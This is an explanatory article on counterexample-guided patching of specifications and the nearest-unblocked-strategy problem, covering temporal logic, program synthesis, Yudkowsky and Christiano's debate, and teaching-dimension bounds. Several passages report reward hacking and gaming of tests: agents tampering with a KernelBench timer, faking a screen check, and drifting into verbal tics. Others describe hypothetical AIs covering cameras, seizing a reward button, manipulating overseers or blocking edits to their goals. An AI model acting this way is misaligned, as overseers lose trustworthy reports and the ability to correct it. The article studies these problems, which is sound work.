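# Counterexample-guided patching of specifications and the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem

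## Specifications, exploits and the patching loop

Counterexample-guided patching is a method for repairing a written objective. A search program looks for behavior that meets the objective but that its author did not want. The author rewords the objective to rule that behavior out, and the search starts again. Engineers apply the method to logical formulas for robots and software, to the test programs that grade artificial intelligence (AI) agents, and to grading rubrics in ordinary language. Legislators do something similar, more slowly and by hand, when they amend a law after people find a way around it. Critics doubt that such repairs ever produce a good objective. They expect whatever is pursuing the objective to move to the most similar loophole still open, and they point out that each repair can introduce a new mistake.

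A *specification* is the written statement of what counts as success. Its author's *intent* is what the author wants, including whatever the specification leaves out. An *exploit* is a behavior that satisfies the specification but violates the intent. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple exploit from KernelBench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must write fast code for graphics processors. The grading program times the agent's code with a Python clock function. An agent can replace that function with one that always returns zero, and the grader reports an infinite speedup for code that is no faster than before.

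### What the text allows and what the author wants

Let S be the set of behaviors that a specification allows and I the set that its author wants. The specification is right when S = I. An exploit is a behavior in S but not in I, meaning that the specification allows it but the author doesn't want it. A specification can also forbid behaviors that the author wants, which are those in I but not in S. Many specifications make both errors.

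Suppose the owner of a household robot asks for a clean floor, and the specification defines "clean" as the robot's camera detecting nothing on the floor. Vacuuming the room is in both sets. Sweeping the dirt under the rug is in S only. Vacuuming around a child's train track is in I only, because the owner would be happy with the result but the camera would still detect the track.

Formal specifications go wrong in the same two ways. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate short programming tasks into logic. One task asks for the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if the list has no such position. Of 30 drafts, 5 were correct. The most common wrong formula, which appeared in 8 drafts, allowed the answer −1 for every list. For the list 6, 0, 1,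 2, 3, the right answer is 1 (positions count from 0), but a faulty program that stopped looking too early and returned −1 still passed. A formula that always requires a drop in the list would make the opposite error, rejecting the correct answer −1 when the numbers never fall.

Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" if it allows only what is wanted and "complete" if it allows everything that is wanted. Lahiri (2026) reverses the two terms in *Intent Formalization*, so readers have to check which definitions a paper uses.

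Experts miss these gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but it required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none repeat. An empty result meets both conditions, whatever the lists contain. The correction was a small change from "only if" to "if and only if".

A computer can work out a good deal about S, because S follows from a text, but it cannot compare S with I, because I exists only in the author's head. *SWE-Proof* (2026) indicates how much this matters. In it, language models had to fix real software faults and prove their fixes correct, and auditors graded the specifications behind the proofs on five properties. In one run, the specification failed to capture what the reported fault required in 48.6 percent of episodes, while none of the other four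 properties failed in more than 11.2 percent.

### Writing conditions about time

Much of the work on repairing specifications uses *temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions over time. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) traces this logic to a 1977 paper by Pnueli. A behavior is represented as a sequence of steps, with a record of which simple facts hold at each step. Readers need only five symbols to follow the rest of the subject.

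| Symbol | Example | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| F, "at some time" | F clean | At some step, the floor is clean. |
| G, "always" | G door-closed | At every step, the front door is closed. |
| ¬, "not" | G ¬stove-on | At no step is the stove on. |
| ∧, "and" | F clean ∧ G door-closed | The floor is clean at some step, and the front door is closed at every step. |
| →, "implies" | G (stove-on → person-in-kitchen) | At every step, if the stove is on, a person is in the kitchen. |

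Even a brief lapse violates G. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a robot's route fails its specification because the robot briefly leaves wifi range. F sets no deadline. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that the operators fix the order of events but not their timing in seconds, so a robot that cleans the floor ten years from now satisfies F clean. Some authors avoid this by using finite runs. In *SafeManip* (2026), a robot safety benchmark, the condition must come true before the run ends.

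The statement "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A robot can therefore satisfy G (dirt-seen → F clean), which looks like an order to clean up every mess, by pointing its camera at the ceiling so that it never sees dirt. The order of the operators matters too. G F clean means that at every step the floor is clean or will be clean later, while F G clean means that from some step onward the floor stays clean. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested people on this notation and found that their translations from English into formulas were "fraught with errors".

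Authors commonly write a specification as several conditions, called *clauses*, joined by ∧. Adding a clause can only shrink S, because any behavior that violated the old formula also violates the longer one. The new clause can remove exploits, but it can also remove behavior the author wanted. It cannot restore behavior that an earlier clause wrongly forbade. To do that, the author has to loosen or rewrite a clause, which may allow new exploits.

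### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

The loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a programmer writes a program with holes in it and a specification, which is a second program, simple and slow, that computes the right answers. Two solvers then take turns. The synthesizer fills the holes so that the program gives the right answer on every input collected so far. The verifier searches all possible inputs for one on which the completed program and the specification disagree. If it finds one, that input joins the collection and the synthesizer tries again. The program is finished when the verifier proves that no such input exists.

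In their largest case, a version of the AES encryption standard, the solvers took 655 rounds and about an hour to fill in tables of 32,768 bits. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík later extended the algorithm to programs with several parts running at once, under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, traces a run small enough to follow by hand. The task is to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. The specification requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

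| Proposed program | Input the verifier returns | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | The result, 0, is less than y. |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | The result, 0, is less than x. |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | The result, 1, equals neither number. |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | The result, 2, equals neither number. |
| if x ≤ y then y, else x | none | The program is correct. |

Each proposal is correct on all the earlier inputs. The synthesizer proposes the constant 1 because 1 is the larger number in both of the first two examples. It tried about 200 expressions in this run, and the four collected inputs ruled out nearly all of them before the verifier had to check them. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, study when such a procedure is guaranteed to terminate.

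The three clauses stay fixed throughout the run. They are the standard for a correct answer and a machine can apply them, so when the verifier returns x = 1, y = 1, no one has to confirm that 2 is wrong.

### Turning the loop on the specification

A *patching loop* repairs a draft specification rather than the draft program repaired in synthesis. An *adversary*, an automated search for exploits, replaces the verifier and supplies whole behaviors instead of inputs. The specification is judged against the author's intent instead of a fixed standard. A counterexample in patching is therefore an exploit that proves the specification wrong, whereas in synthesis it is an input that proves the program wrong.

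The adversary can be a prompted language model. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) gives a model a task description and a deliberately weakened formal contract, then asks it for code that passes verification under the contract but violates the description. A verifier can check the code against the contract but not against the description. The specification's author, or a stand-in, must therefore judge whether the author would have wanted each behavior the adversary finds, and a wrong judgment leads to a repair that moves the specification away from what the author intended.

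One round has four steps.

1. **Search.** The adversary looks for a behavior that satisfies the current specification without doing what the author wanted. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tell an AI agent to earn full marks on a task without completing it, and let it read the grading program while it tries.

2. **Judge.** Someone decides whether the behavior is an exploit or a legitimate success. Zeng and colleagues give this job to a separate language model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, run a reference program and treat its output as the right answer. A different Dai, with another team, found a way to avoid judging each answer's content. In Wei Dai, Liu and colleagues' *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*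 (2026), one model writes an answer meant to be as useless as possible while scoring well on a rubric, and also an honest answer without sight of the rubric. The rubric needs repair unless the honest answer wins by at least 0.20.

3. **Patch.** A *patch* is a change to the specification in response to a counterexample. Ye and colleagues keep a map from each test to the requirement behind it, so that a failed test points to the clause that needs changing and the rest of the specification can stay as it is.

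4. **Check the patch.** Zeng and colleagues apply three checks. A reviewer rejects patches that weaken the grading or change what the task means, the new grading program must accept a stock of known honest solutions, and an agent that has seen none of this must still be able to solve the task. Ye and colleagues rerun every test accumulated so far.

Then the search resumes against the new version. The loop stops when the adversary finds no exploit or the budget runs out. A failed search is a weaker guarantee than the verifier's proof in synthesis, because a better adversary might still find an exploit. After three failed attempts, Zhong and colleagues declare a task robust only "against the current hacker".

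Patches also differ in kind. Zhong and colleagues mention two possible remedies for the KernelBench clock, adding a check that nobody has tampered with the clock function and moving the timing into a separate process that the agent cannot modify. The second is a *structural repair*, a change that removes the opportunity for a whole class of exploits, so nobody has to list the ways to tamper with a clock first.

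### Two worries

The first worry is that an optimizer will replace a forbidden exploit with a similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, uses its title as the term for the allowed behavior most similar to the one just forbidden, which an optimizer is likely to choose next. For example, if the robot's owner forbids it to hide dirt under the rug, the robot might hide the dirt under the sofa.

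Zhong and colleagues examined a real task in which an agent had to set up a virtual screen that reports three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the reporting program with a script that printed the three expected lines. Checking that the reporting program is genuine stops only the last exploit. This is evidence that a single task can have many exploits, but it doesn't show whether an optimizer goes to the nearest one or whether the exploits eventually run out.

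The second worry is that the patch itself is wrong. It may miss the exploit it was meant to stop. Wei Dai and colleagues found enough incorrect fixes in their rubrics to give them their own category. Or the patch may forbid behavior the author wanted to allow, which is called *over-restriction*. This happened to Zhong and colleagues on KernelBench, where they checked each patch against a single reference solution to save effort. The model writing the patches blocked several real exploits, but it also blocked a standard function for compiling C++ code from within Python. The check did not catch the mistake because the reference solution never called that function.

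Addressing either worry can make the other worse. If the owner forbids the robot to touch the rug, the robot can't put dirt under it, even by a method nobody has thought of, but it also can't vacuum the rug.

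## The argument that a blocked optimizer finds the nearest similar exploit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, uses an invented story about an AI whose goal is human happiness to explain why he expects a blocked optimizer to find similar exploits. In the version on Arbital, the AI starts by organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers give it more computing power, it thinks of more ways to make people happy and starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from its score for any event in which it administers heroin. Several more rounds of exploits and patches follow.

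| The AI's next plan | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people cocaine | Giving people any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that is not on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine that administers heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will |
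| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last penalty, the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing its goals. It notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of opiates and then take care of the twitching bodies.

Each new plan depends on both a penalty on the old plan and a wider set of options. Yudkowsky writes that the AI may settle on something acceptable right after a patch, and that the next exploit appears only once the AI can think of it. A patching loop that stops when its adversary finds nothing could easily stop before then. The clause on involuntary drugging is also too restrictive at first, so the programmers have to adjust it to keep the AI from trying to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

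Yudkowsky concedes that the story might end less badly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, never deceived them, and let them edit its goals, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on that.

### The conditions the argument needs

The argument applies to a system that searches for whatever meets some criterion. If heroin scores well because it makes people happy, banning it doesn't change the criterion, so other things that make people happy will still score well. The system doesn't have to be good at its task. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

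The search must also take place in a rich domain. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich if people can't search through all of its best strategies and can't use its known rules to prove that a given event will never happen. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Suppose an author forbids a program to play in the center. The program will still make some next-best move, such as taking a corner, but no other square works almost like the center. The center lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two. The author can confirm that there is no close substitute by checking all nine squares.

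This holds only for tic-tac-toe as a mathematical object. *Rich domain* ranks a real game of tic-tac-toe, with a board and an opponent in a room, as richer than abstract chess or go. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, including drugging the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while the opponent looks away. But a physical connection alone does not create an exploit. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but according to the entry, an AI probably could not use this to control anything. In KernelBench, a more ordinary case, replacing the clock was an available move even though writing fast code sounds like a narrow task.

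The last condition is that the author has no exact definition of what is good in that domain, as with happiness. Chess doesn't meet this condition. Its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches about which positions count as winning, even though nobody can list every good move.

Yudkowsky expects such definitions to stay out of reach because human values are complex. The word "poisonous", for example, feels like one simple idea, but the set of molecules it covers is so irregular that describing it in chemical terms would take a great deal of detail. "Make people happy, but not in a weird, worthless way" likewise seems simple, and it would work as an instruction if the AI already had the human concept of worthlessness. Without that concept, Yudkowsky argues, a few patches or a set of labeled examples will probably leave some dimension uncovered.

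Language models weaken this step somewhat, because an author can now write "poisonous" in a clause and have a model interpret it. But an optimizer can then search for substances that the model misjudges.

Yudkowsky prefers that the AI work within a set of strategies people have approved in advance, rather than choose from every conceivable strategy except those on a list of bans. If S is what the specification allows and I is what the author wants, this means starting with a small S inside I and enlarging it cautiously. The drawback is over-restriction, because the AI is not allowed to use a good strategy until someone has approved it.

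### When the next choice is the nearest one

The phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" implies that the optimizer's next exploit will resemble the blocked one, which the conditions above don't guarantee. Let X be the set of available behaviors, U(x) the score of behavior x, and B the forbidden region. The optimizer picks the highest-scoring behavior in X that is outside B.

In one important case, the choice always lies on the edge of the ban. Suppose X is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two behaviors in X stays in X. Suppose U is concave, meaning that along any such line the score is at least as high as a straight-line interpolation between the scores at the two ends. Finally, suppose U has a single peak, x\*, inside B, and B is open (it doesn't include its boundary).

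Let y be the best behavior still allowed, and imagine that y is not on the boundary of B. A small enough step from y then stays outside B. Take that step toward the peak, to the point z = (1 − t)y + tx\*, where t is a small positive number. Because U is concave and U(x\*) is greater than U(y),

U(z) ≥ (1 − t)U(y) + tU(x\*) > U(y).

So z is allowed and scores higher than y, which contradicts the assumption that y was best. Otherwise y would be a second peak, which a concave function with a single highest point cannot have. The best allowed behavior therefore lies on the boundary of B. *A Polynomial-Space Finite Algorithm for Solving a Class of Reverse Convex Programs* (Kuno and Shiguro, 2007) gives a well-known version of this result for linear scores. If removing an open convex region lowers the best achievable score, every best remaining point lies on that region's boundary.

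For example, suppose a delivery robot scores best at 8 kilometers per hour. If its owner forbids anything above 6, the robot drives at exactly 6. If the owner should have set the limit at 5, the robot drives 1 kilometer per hour too fast, which is the most the limit allows.

The best allowed point can lie on the boundary of the forbidden region without being the closest one to the old choice. For example, the score −x² − 100y² peaks where x and y are both 0. If we forbid the rectangle in which x is between −3 and 3 and y is between −1 and 1, the closest allowed points are 1 unit from the peak, at y = 1 and y = −1, and they score −100. The optimizer instead moves 3 units, to x = 3 or x = −3, where the score is −9. It does choose a nearest allowed point when the score depends only on the distance from the peak and falls as that distance grows.

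When the objective has two peaks, the optimizer's next choice can be far from the one that was blocked. Let U(x) be the larger of 10 − |x| and 9 − |x − 100|, which has a peak of height 10 at 0 and another of height 9 at 100. If the author forbids everything within 0.5 of the first peak, the best remaining choice is at the edge of the ban and scores 9.5. If the author forbids everything within 2, the edge scores only 8 and the optimizer moves to 100. An author who widened the ban little by little would see small evasions until the ban extended more than 1 from the first peak, and then a sudden jump to something unfamiliar.

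The household robot can show the same pattern. Suppose it earns 10 points when its camera detects nothing on the floor and loses one point for each minute it takes.

| Behavior | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the dirt under the rug | 1 | 9 |
| Sweep the dirt under the sofa | 2 | 8 |
| Cover the camera | 3 | 7 |
| Sweep the dirt behind the bookcase | 4 | 6 |
| Vacuum the room | 5 | 5 |

When the owner forbids hiding dirt under the rug, the robot hides it under the sofa, as Yudkowsky would predict. When the owner forbids that too, the robot covers its camera, although hiding the dirt behind the bookcase is much more similar to what it did before. Once the owner has also forbidden covering the camera and hiding dirt behind the bookcase, the robot vacuums. In every round, the robot takes the next best behavior that is still allowed, which may be a similar exploit, an unrelated one or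 what the owner wanted.

There are still reasons to expect the next best behavior to resemble the banned one fairly often. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, gives one in the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. An optimizer tried the banned behavior because it scored well, so similar behaviors probably score well too. This assumes that small changes in behavior usually cause small changes in score, as they do around each peak in the examples above.

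A similar pattern appears in research on probabilistic models, where no misbehavior is involved. Programs that interpret images, for example, may look for the most probable way to label every part of a picture. Batra et al. (2012), in *Diverse M-Best Solutions in Markov Random Fields*, note that when existing methods list the next most probable solutions, these tend to be very similar to the best one and to each other. Their algorithm avoids this by rewarding each new solution for being different from the earlier ones. An adversary in a patching loop could search for exploits in the same way, and might show the specification's author unrelated exploits before an optimizer finds them.

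A real contest produced exploits whose similarity depends on how one describes them. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Douglas Lenat recalls how his program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko used warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that stay behind the lines, so that damaged ships could trade places with fresh ones. The tournament directors slowed these swaps, but Lenat thought the new rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility. Sinking a ship is a very different action from moving it to the rear, but both get a damaged ship out of the way.

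The boundary argument also assumes that B is a strict ban, whereas the programmers in Yudkowsky's story use a penalty. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that an algorithm can violate such a "soft constraint" if the gain is large enough. If heroin were worth 150 points and the best alternative 30, heroin would still score higher after a penalty of 100, with 50 points. A penalty works like a ban only when it exceeds the difference between the best score inside B and the best score outside it.

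Relying on penalties alone causes the opposite problem. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. When training penalized violations but did not reward the outcome, the system learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful, which was about as far as it could get from the behavior the penalties were meant to correct. Its success rate fell to zero in every run.

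### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with most of Yudkowsky's reasoning, but in comments on the Arbital entry he treats the problem as a reductio against building AI to pursue an explicit, directly written goal. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system to maximize something while using ad hoc penalties to rule out bad solutions, "because that looks totally doomed". He expects any design with this problem to be unworkable for many other reasons too. He concludes that if people want to maximize something they can't define, they will need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition.

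Yudkowsky replies by suggesting that he and Christiano really differ on whether advanced agents will choose actions by their consequences, or at least maximize something over a rich space. He thinks they will, and he guesses that Christiano doesn't, because Christiano has in mind "approval-directed" agents, which do what an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bets that these agents would also maximize something once someone worked out the design in more detail.

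Christiano partly concedes this point in an essay from his blog that appears on Arbital. *In defense of maximization* describes a system whose overseer reviews a small fraction of its proposed actions. The system chooses each action to maximize the approval that action would receive if reviewed. Christiano admits that approval is only a proxy for good results and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The most approved action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or even one that takes over the overseer's computer as soon as it appears on the screen.

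Christiano still doesn't consider this a deal-breaker. The overseer approves actions rather than outcomes, which leaves the system fewer ways to go wrong. Other AI systems of similar ability can point out objections, for instance by arguing for a rival proposal. Somewhat weaker systems can look for flaws in the approval process before it goes into use, which matters most for flaws that would do irreversible damage before anyone could patch them. Christiano would also like the overseer's approval to guide the system's internal reasoning, so that it never searches for ways to fool the overseer, but he says the biggest open question is whether this is feasible.

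The two still disagree about whether workable designs will maximize anything in the relevant sense, and the essay suggests a further disagreement about oversight. If an approval-directed agent does maximize approval, the overseer takes the place of the exact statement of value that nobody can write, so the agent's safety depends on whether an overseer with AI assistance can recognize a bad action that was chosen to look good.

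Christiano's forecast about what people would build now has at least one clear counterexample. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) train language models on a reward model's score minus penalties from a growing list. The reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 sampled answers and may add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to score highly. Another model checks every answer against the list and subtracts 0.5 for each match.

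Compared with training on the reward model alone, adding the penalties raised a clinical counselor model's score on an outside test of mental health support from 3.39 to 3.84, and a creative writing model's score from 56.0 to 60.8. After training without them, the counselor began about 60 percent of its replies with "Okay", and nearly every story by the creative writing model contained the word "galactic".

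Some details fit Yudkowsky's argument better. Even with penalties, the "Okay" habit spread at the usual pace until a penalty named it explicitly, so the earlier penalties hadn't taught the model to avoid verbal tics in general. The most common habits never disappeared completely. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model to correct the exploits they had found, the next training run produced mostly different ones.

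This is decent evidence that not every system with ad hoc penalties is "totally doomed", but weaker evidence about the systems that worried Yudkowsky. The training lasted 200 steps on one kind of task at a time, and the researchers could keep adding penalties throughout. Their method can penalize a behavior only after it appears, which would be too late for an exploit that does its damage the first time.

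### Reading a patch as evidence of what the author wants

Yudkowsky's AI interprets each penalty literally. A person who is told not to sweep dirt under the rug understands not to sweep it under the sofa either, and an AI might learn to make the same inference. Armstrong gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner then adds clauses for blue, red and mauve-turquoise vases. Armstrong suggests giving the robot these clauses as examples and letting it work out what they have in common, which might lead it to conclude that it shouldn't break vases. He adds that even the first clause requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

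The vases are an easy case because all the clauses concern the same kind of object. Armstrong's harder list forbids breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying a drunk person's orders. He asks whether an AI could infer from this list that it also shouldn't imprison small children, and he leaves the question open. In a later comment, apparently his, he says he no longer really agrees with the post, but he doesn't say which parts he has abandoned.

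Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn a similar idea into mathematics. Their robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote as a clue to the reward function that the designer had in mind. The key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environments they were thinking about:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in those environments)

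β measures how good the designer is at this job. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the written reward to compute a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer writes the reward for training maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and never thinks about lava, which the robot encounters only later. On the training maps, a reward with a penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior as one with no lava term or even a bonus for lava. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about how bad lava is.

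A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the true value of crossing a lava square, and the crossing saves 4 points of travel. The average value is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected score crosses and gains 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among its candidate rewards. Crossing then scores −10 + 4 = −6, so the robot goes around.

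This worked reliably on small simulated maps where the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no signal for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of sensor readings that matched behavior planned from the classifier's labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

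The method could treat a patch similarly. If the owner has only seen dirt hidden under the rug, "don't hide dirt under the rug" and "don't hide dirt anywhere" would have solved the owner's problem equally well. A cautious robot should allow for both readings and not hide dirt under the sofa either, but to do this it needs to know what the owner had seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. By the same logic, an owner who objected to breaking any vase would have said "any vase", so a ban on breaking white ones would imply that blue ones may be broken. The broader reading makes sense if the robot knows that the owner wrote the ban after seeing a single white vase break.

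The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates the robot considers. In the experiments every candidate was a weighted sum of measured features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a poor choice of features could leave out the true reward. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's complaint about exact statements of value, because the designer has to supply a set of candidates that includes the true reward rather than write it down exactly. The method also uses a simple model of the designer's mistakes, which doesn't allow for people who repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

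Caution brings back over-restriction, because a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask its designer about unfamiliar cases, which would again involve human judgment, but before the robot acts rather than after.

A learner can also infer the wrong rule from good patches. One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* expects neural networks to favor simple rules, so that they would learn "don't break vases" more readily than a long list of vase colors. Another replies that the simplest rule is sometimes a bad one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any description of what they value, and it gives the AI a reason to seize the button. Armstrong similarly worries that the AI will learn to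 manipulate the human. Patches are especially prone to this problem because an author can write one only after noticing a behavior, so the same list of patches fits "avoid what the author notices" as well as it fits "avoid what the author dislikes".

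## What can be proved about when patching ends, with a worked example

The patching in Yudkowsky's story never ends, whereas the synthesizer produced a correct program for returning the larger of two numbers on its fifth try. Researchers have proved several results about when counterexample-guided synthesis must end, and some also hold when the loop repairs a specification instead of a program.

### Guarantees from program synthesis

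*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2017) represents a program as the set of behaviors it produces. The synthesizer has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct, and it learns about the correct one only through examples. If the list is finite, the synthesizer must succeed, because every counterexample rules out at least the candidate just proposed and the synthesizer never proposes a candidate that conflicts with an earlier example. With 1,000 candidates, it needs at most 999 counterexamples.

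If the list is infinite, the synthesizer might rule out one candidate after another forever. Success then means settling on the correct program after finitely many examples, even if the synthesizer can't tell that it has done so. For some infinite lists, a few examples are enough. In their earlier paper, Jha and Seshia describe a program that must accept the points of a small square, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and reject all others. The candidates are all rectangles with whole-number corners. Suppose the synthesizer starts by accepting every point, and the verifier always returns the wrongly accepted point closest to the center. It might return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Because the target is a rectangle around the center, each point also lets the synthesizer reject everything beyond it, so these four points determine the four sides.

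Other targets are impossible to learn without counterexamples. Suppose the correct program accepts either every string of letters or every string except one. However many acceptable strings the synthesizer receives, one it hasn't received might be the exception. But if it proposes "every string" when there is an exception, a single counterexample identifies it. Similarly, an author can't prove that a specification has no exploit just by watching a system behave well.

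Programmers like small counterexamples because they make errors easier to locate, but Jha and Seshia prove that a synthesizer can't learn anything from a verifier that always returns the smallest one that it couldn't learn from an ordinary verifier. Given any counterexample, the synthesizer can query the ordinary verifier about each smaller behavior in turn and find the smallest counterexample itself.

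Limiting the size of counterexamples can leave mistakes undetected. Suppose the correct set is either all whole numbers or all whole numbers up to some maximum, and the verifier reports only counterexamples below 100. If the maximum is 5,000 and the synthesizer proposes all whole numbers, every mistake lies above 5,000 and the verifier reports nothing. An adversary that tries only short plans would miss long exploits in the same way.

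Jha and Seshia also consider a verifier that reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far, much as software testers look for faults by altering runs that worked. Under this limit, a synthesizer that remembers every example can no longer find some targets. They conclude that a synthesizer with limited memory also loses some targets but can find others that it couldn't find before.

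These theorems concern which targets a synthesizer can learn at all. They don't establish whether some counterexamples help it learn faster, but there is some evidence that they do. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), language models had to infer regular expressions (patterns that match text). Counterexamples from a verifier improved their results substantially, especially when given in clusters.

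### Teaching dimension

For finite lists, there is a measure of how many examples a learner needs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagine a helpful teacher who knows the target and chooses the most informative examples, each labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. For every candidate, they count the fewest examples that rule out all the others. The *teaching dimension* of the list is the largest of these counts:

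TD(C) = max over c in C of (the size of the smallest set of labeled examples that fits c and no other candidate)

Suppose a delivery robot's owner has in mind a speed limit that is a whole number from 0 to 10 kilometers per hour. There are 11 candidates, but the teaching dimension is only 2, because the fastest acceptable speed and the slowest unacceptable one are enough to identify the limit. Now suppose the owner has 50 vases of different colors and might or might not mind the robot breaking each one. If the owner's answer for one vase can't be inferred from the answers for the others, the teaching dimension is 50.

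Jha and Seshia prove that a synthesizer needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension to identify the hardest target on its list. The bound applies when the examples alone must identify the target. A synthesizer can finish sooner if it happens to guess correctly and the verifier confirms the guess.

Patching can also take much longer, because a verifier, unlike a teacher, need not choose the most useful counterexamples. If the true speed limit is 5 and the synthesizer first proposes 10, the verifier may object to a speed of 10, then 9, then 8, then 7, then 6. If it had objected to 6 first, the synthesizer could have moved straight to 5. Finding the smallest set of examples can be hard even for someone who knows the target. Jha and Seshia show that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

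Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is never more than the number of candidates minus one, and they describe a list that reaches this maximum. One candidate accepts every behavior, and each of the others accepts every behavior except one. A single example is enough to identify a target that has an exception, but if the target has none, the teacher must show every behavior, because each example rules out only one rival. Without the candidate that accepts everything, the teaching dimension of the list falls to 1. Similarly, in a patching loop, one exploit proves that a specification is wrong, but if any behavior might be the only exploit, the author has to rule out every behavior to show that the specification is right.

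### Which assumptions fail in patching

These results apply to patching if we treat specifications as the candidate programs and the author's intent as the correct program. If the author chooses from a finite list of specifications, one of which matches the intent, the loop must end for the same reason as before. But several of the assumptions are harder to satisfy in patching.

Jha and Seshia assume that every answer the synthesizer receives is correct, but in patching, one wrong judgment by the author or a stand-in can permanently remove the right specification from the list. Jha and Seshia also distinguish a verifier that always returns a counterexample when one exists from a weaker verifier that may fail to find one, and most adversaries are of the weaker kind.

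The right specification may not be on the list. For example, if a robot can't detect stale coffee, its owner can't write a usable clause about it. The synthesizer in these proofs also stays consistent with every earlier example, but a person who rewrites a clause may allow an old exploit again.

Counterexamples of only one kind aren't enough either. A verifier that looks only for unwanted behavior would accept a specification that forbids everything. Jha and Seshia avoid this by also giving the synthesizer examples of correct behavior. Zeng and colleagues get the same protection by checking patches against a stock of honest solutions.

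In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) offer a different guarantee for loops in which a language model writes code and a verifier checks it. They divide the work into four stages and assume that each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, whatever happened before. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ. The average total is 8 attempts if δ is 0.5 and 40 if δ is 0.1.

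Their results from more than 90,000 trials fit the formula closely, but the trials were simulations that assumed the same probabilities as the formula, so they are weak evidence about real language models. In patching, critics would dispute the assumption that every attempt has some fixed chance of success, because an author who can't express the intent has no chance, however many attempts are available.

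### A bound on the number of rounds

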